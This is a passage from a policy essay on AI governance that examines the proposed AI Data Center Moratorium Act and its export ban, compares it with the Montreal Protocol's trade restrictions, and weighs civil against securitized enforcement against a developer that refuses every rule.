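In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that mixes the two kinds of power in a less familiar way. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed new safeguards. The government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise household electricity bills or worsen climate change, and nearby communities could reject them.

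The domestic half meets every test for civil enforcement. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center, and it could issue subpoenas, send inspectors and refuse future permits. The reports would cover water, wages, finances, cooling chemicals and noise, but not chips or training runs, so inspectors might still not know what models the owner was training there.

Section 4 is an export control. Commerce would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI training and use, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires. The section uses the definition of "export" in the 2018 act that Lutnick invoked against Anthropic.

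The ban would be very broad and would take effect when the bill became law, before the United States had the required laws itself. Few countries, if any, give communities a veto over data centers, deny those centers all subsidies, and also approve AI products before release. If Commerce read "comparable" strictly, it would have to stop sales to close allies as well as to China. This would be somewhat fair, since American companies could not build new data centers either.

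The export ban also closes a gap in the moratorium. Without it, an American company could ship its chips abroad and build there. The ban's effect would depend largely on how Commerce treated chips that never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

The sponsors' reason for the ban is unusual for an export control. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, says the ban would stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The bill mentions neither China nor national security. It quotes warnings about human extinction, which could be a first step toward securitizing AI, but then sends the problem to Congress for ordinary legislation. The bill's weak point is that it does not say how a refused exporter or a foreign government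 could challenge a decision. It also sets no penalties of its own.

Most of the bill's organized support came from environmental groups and unions. Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* backed it as soon as it was announced. In June, Food & Water Watch organized a letter to Congress calling for a moratorium, signed by more than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. MediaJustice, which campaigns on technology and racial justice, also backed a moratorium. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) discusses pollution, water, electricity prices and lost jobs, and mentions the Sanders bill, but leaves out exports. The letter's signers therefore endorsed a moratorium, and it would be wrong to count them as supporters of Section 4.

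The American Association of University Professors says it formally endorsed the bill. The endorsement covers the export ban but gives little indication of whether the professors had considered that provision. None of the best-known ethics critics seems to have publicly supported or opposed Section 4.

That silence is weak evidence of approval, but it counts against premise three. If the critics and their allies objected to export controls in general, some of them would probably have complained about the one in the most prominent left-wing bill on AI. An organization that endorsed the whole bill and also condemned all export controls could fairly be accused of inconsistency.

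The reported opposition to the bill was about China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). He was objecting to the halt in construction. The bill's export ban would also keep American hardware from China unless China adopted comparable laws. Daly thought the bill unlikely to advance. Ocasio-Cortez introduced her version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House sent it to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

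### The Montreal Protocol

Refusing to trade with countries that lack a safeguard has worked before, under the Montreal Protocol. This 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it.

The negotiators had to deal with the risk that factories would move to countries that hadn't given up CFCs and sell their products back to those that had. Article 4 of the treaty made that unprofitable. From 1990 the parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They later also banned imports from those countries of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty therefore lost both suppliers and customers, and its loss grew each time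 another country joined. It could avoid the restrictions without joining if it submitted data showing that it met the treaty's limits.

The treaty also helped developing countries by giving them a ten-year grace period, and in 1990 the parties created a fund through which richer countries would pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade restrictions and the money came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

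Customs officers and licensing offices enforce the rules. If a party breaks them, the others can offer it assistance, issue a caution, or suspend its privileges under the treaty, including those on trade. The treaty does not authorize military force. This enforcement has not prevented all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for years, although governments reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

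| Test | Directive to Anthropic | Moratorium bill | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state watches | One company, its foreign users and foreign staff | Data center operators; foreign buyers of AI hardware | Makers and traders of listed chemicals |
| Stated purpose | Keeping models from foreign military intelligence | Protecting workers, consumers, the environment and humanity | Protecting the ozone layer and human health |
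| Institution | Commerce Department | Energy Department at home, Commerce Department for exports | National customs and licensing offices; meetings of the parties |
| Publicity and appeal | Confidential letter, exempt from the usual judicial review | Public reports at home; no stated appeal on exports | Public rules and joint decisions; appeals depend on national law |
| Reach abroad | Foreign nationals everywhere | Countries without comparable laws | Trade with countries outside the treaty |
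| Final sanction | Criminal and civil penalties | Refused permits and exports; no penalties of its own | Loss of trade in listed goods |
| Overall | Securitized | Civil at home, mixed abroad | Civil |

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can put pressure on countries outside it without soldiers or spies, but it is much weaker evidence that the same pressure would work for AI.

Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs and sell them to the same customers, and people could still refrigerate their food. A company barred from training a larger model has no equivalent substitute to sell, and a country that expects great wealth or military power from AI would give up far more by accepting such a limit than countries gave up by phasing out CFCs.

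Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with CFCs. CFCs escape into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure them. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but it leaves nothing in the air that they could sample.

The parties also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Most of what AI produces poses the same problem. A customs officer can find the coolant in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an engineer used an unlawful model to design the refrigerator.

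Chips are the closest match to CFCs because a few companies make them and they have to be shipped. But a developer can keep using and copying a model after the last chip arrives, while a country making refrigerators with CFCs needs a continuing supply.

Trade law may be a further obstacle. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that commercial AI models and chips do not qualify for the national security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods. If this is right, a government would do better to defend its AI trade rules under the agreement's exceptions for health and natural resources, and describing a restriction as a security measure could make it easier to challenge.

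### A developer that refuses every rule

The hardest case for the ethics critics is a laboratory in a country that has joined no AI treaty. Its government has its own chips and power stations, sells no AI services abroad, and is paying for a system far more capable than other countries allow. It ignores letters from foreign regulators. Civil penalties work by taking away something the offender wants or by bringing its managers before a court, and neither seems possible here. Clearview had far fewer resources and still defied several European regulators.

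The first possible answer is trade conditions. Other countries could refuse to sell chips or manufacturing equipment to the laboratory's country until it accepted the rule. Graylin and Rosenwasser think denying technology to rivals fails, and their best evidence is China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip. After Washington approved limited sales to China, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. A threat to withhold chips has little force against a government that has already turned them down. Liu and Lee likewise argue that export controls often push China toward self-reliance.

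The rest of Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is less convincing. They report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That shows that many customers like cheap models they can run themselves, but Chinese laboratories might still have progressed faster with unlimited American chips.

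Making chip sales conditional on limits to AI training may also work better than simply refusing to sell. American chip controls apply to particular countries. A Chinese law capping AI training would not by itself lift them, though it would under a rule modeled on the Montreal Protocol. China would have less reason to build its own supply of chips if it could buy foreign ones by accepting the same limits as everyone else. But the offer would matter only to a government that valued the chips more than the forbidden system.

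The second answer is market access, which suits companies with foreign customers. The European Commission's power to close the EU market is a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, but a weaker one to a developer that gives its models away. On June 13, the day after the directive to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and run on their own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this and two other foreign releases as responses to the directive, though at most the timing and advertising were, since no developer can train a model overnight. Closing a market after such a release would not recall the copies already downloaded. A military laboratory might have no foreign customers to lose.

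China is not such a country, though opponents sometimes speak as if it were. Chinese law requires AI services to pass a security assessment before they reach the public, and by the end of 2025 developers had registered more than 700 large models. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China was already regulating while American companies said they could not slow down because China would not. That conclusion goes too far, because the assessments apply to public services and do not cover the size of training runs. But a government that already makes its companies register models has officials and procedures it could use to enforce a cap, if it ever agreed to one.

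A country could also adopt limits on its own. Like a national cap, these limits can serve domestic aims, such as preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they do not stop the foreign laboratory. If legislators fear superintelligence, a rule that binds only American companies might do little more than change who builds it.

Supporters of unilateral limits can argue that some country has to go first. The moratorium bill quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favoring a slowdown if others joined. If one country stopped, it would at least test whether such people meant it. If they didn't, the harm to that country would depend on its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the US lead was only about six months in 2025.

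The remaining answer is to accept that some development will not be stopped and to prepare for the results, for instance by securing hospitals, banks and power grids against attack. A critic who thinks the foreign laboratory is wasting its money on an impossible machine can easily accept this, but someone who fears extinction cannot.

Securitized enforcement would not always do better, however. If the laboratory belonged to a state with nuclear weapons, attacking it could start the kind of war that enforcement was supposed to make unnecessary. Sanctions and sabotage might delay the work, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Anyone who wants the United States, China or Russia to accept a cap probably has to bargain for it. The draft superintelligence agreement takes this approach, starting with a deal between the two leading powers. If either refuses, that is a problem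 for every proposed cap, whoever is supposed to enforce it.

The charge is strongest when a critic who wants a worldwide cap has to deal with a weaker country. Suppose a small state without nuclear weapons shelters a rich developer that has stockpiled chips. Its neighbors could cut off its banks, imports and internet connections, which would badly hurt a small economy, and most such governments would probably give in. If this one did not, an attack might still succeed, and the critic would have to decide whether to allow it.

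She might reply that AI law does not need a military clause for so rare an event, because the United Nations Charter already lets the Security Council authorize force against a threat to international peace, after a public vote. Relying on the Council as a last resort would avoid the need for a permanent security agency for AI. But the permanent members would never authorize force against themselves, and they might not agree to authorize it against anyone else. A critic who gave this answer would also have accepted securitized enforcement in one extreme case, so she could no longer say that she rejects it on principle.
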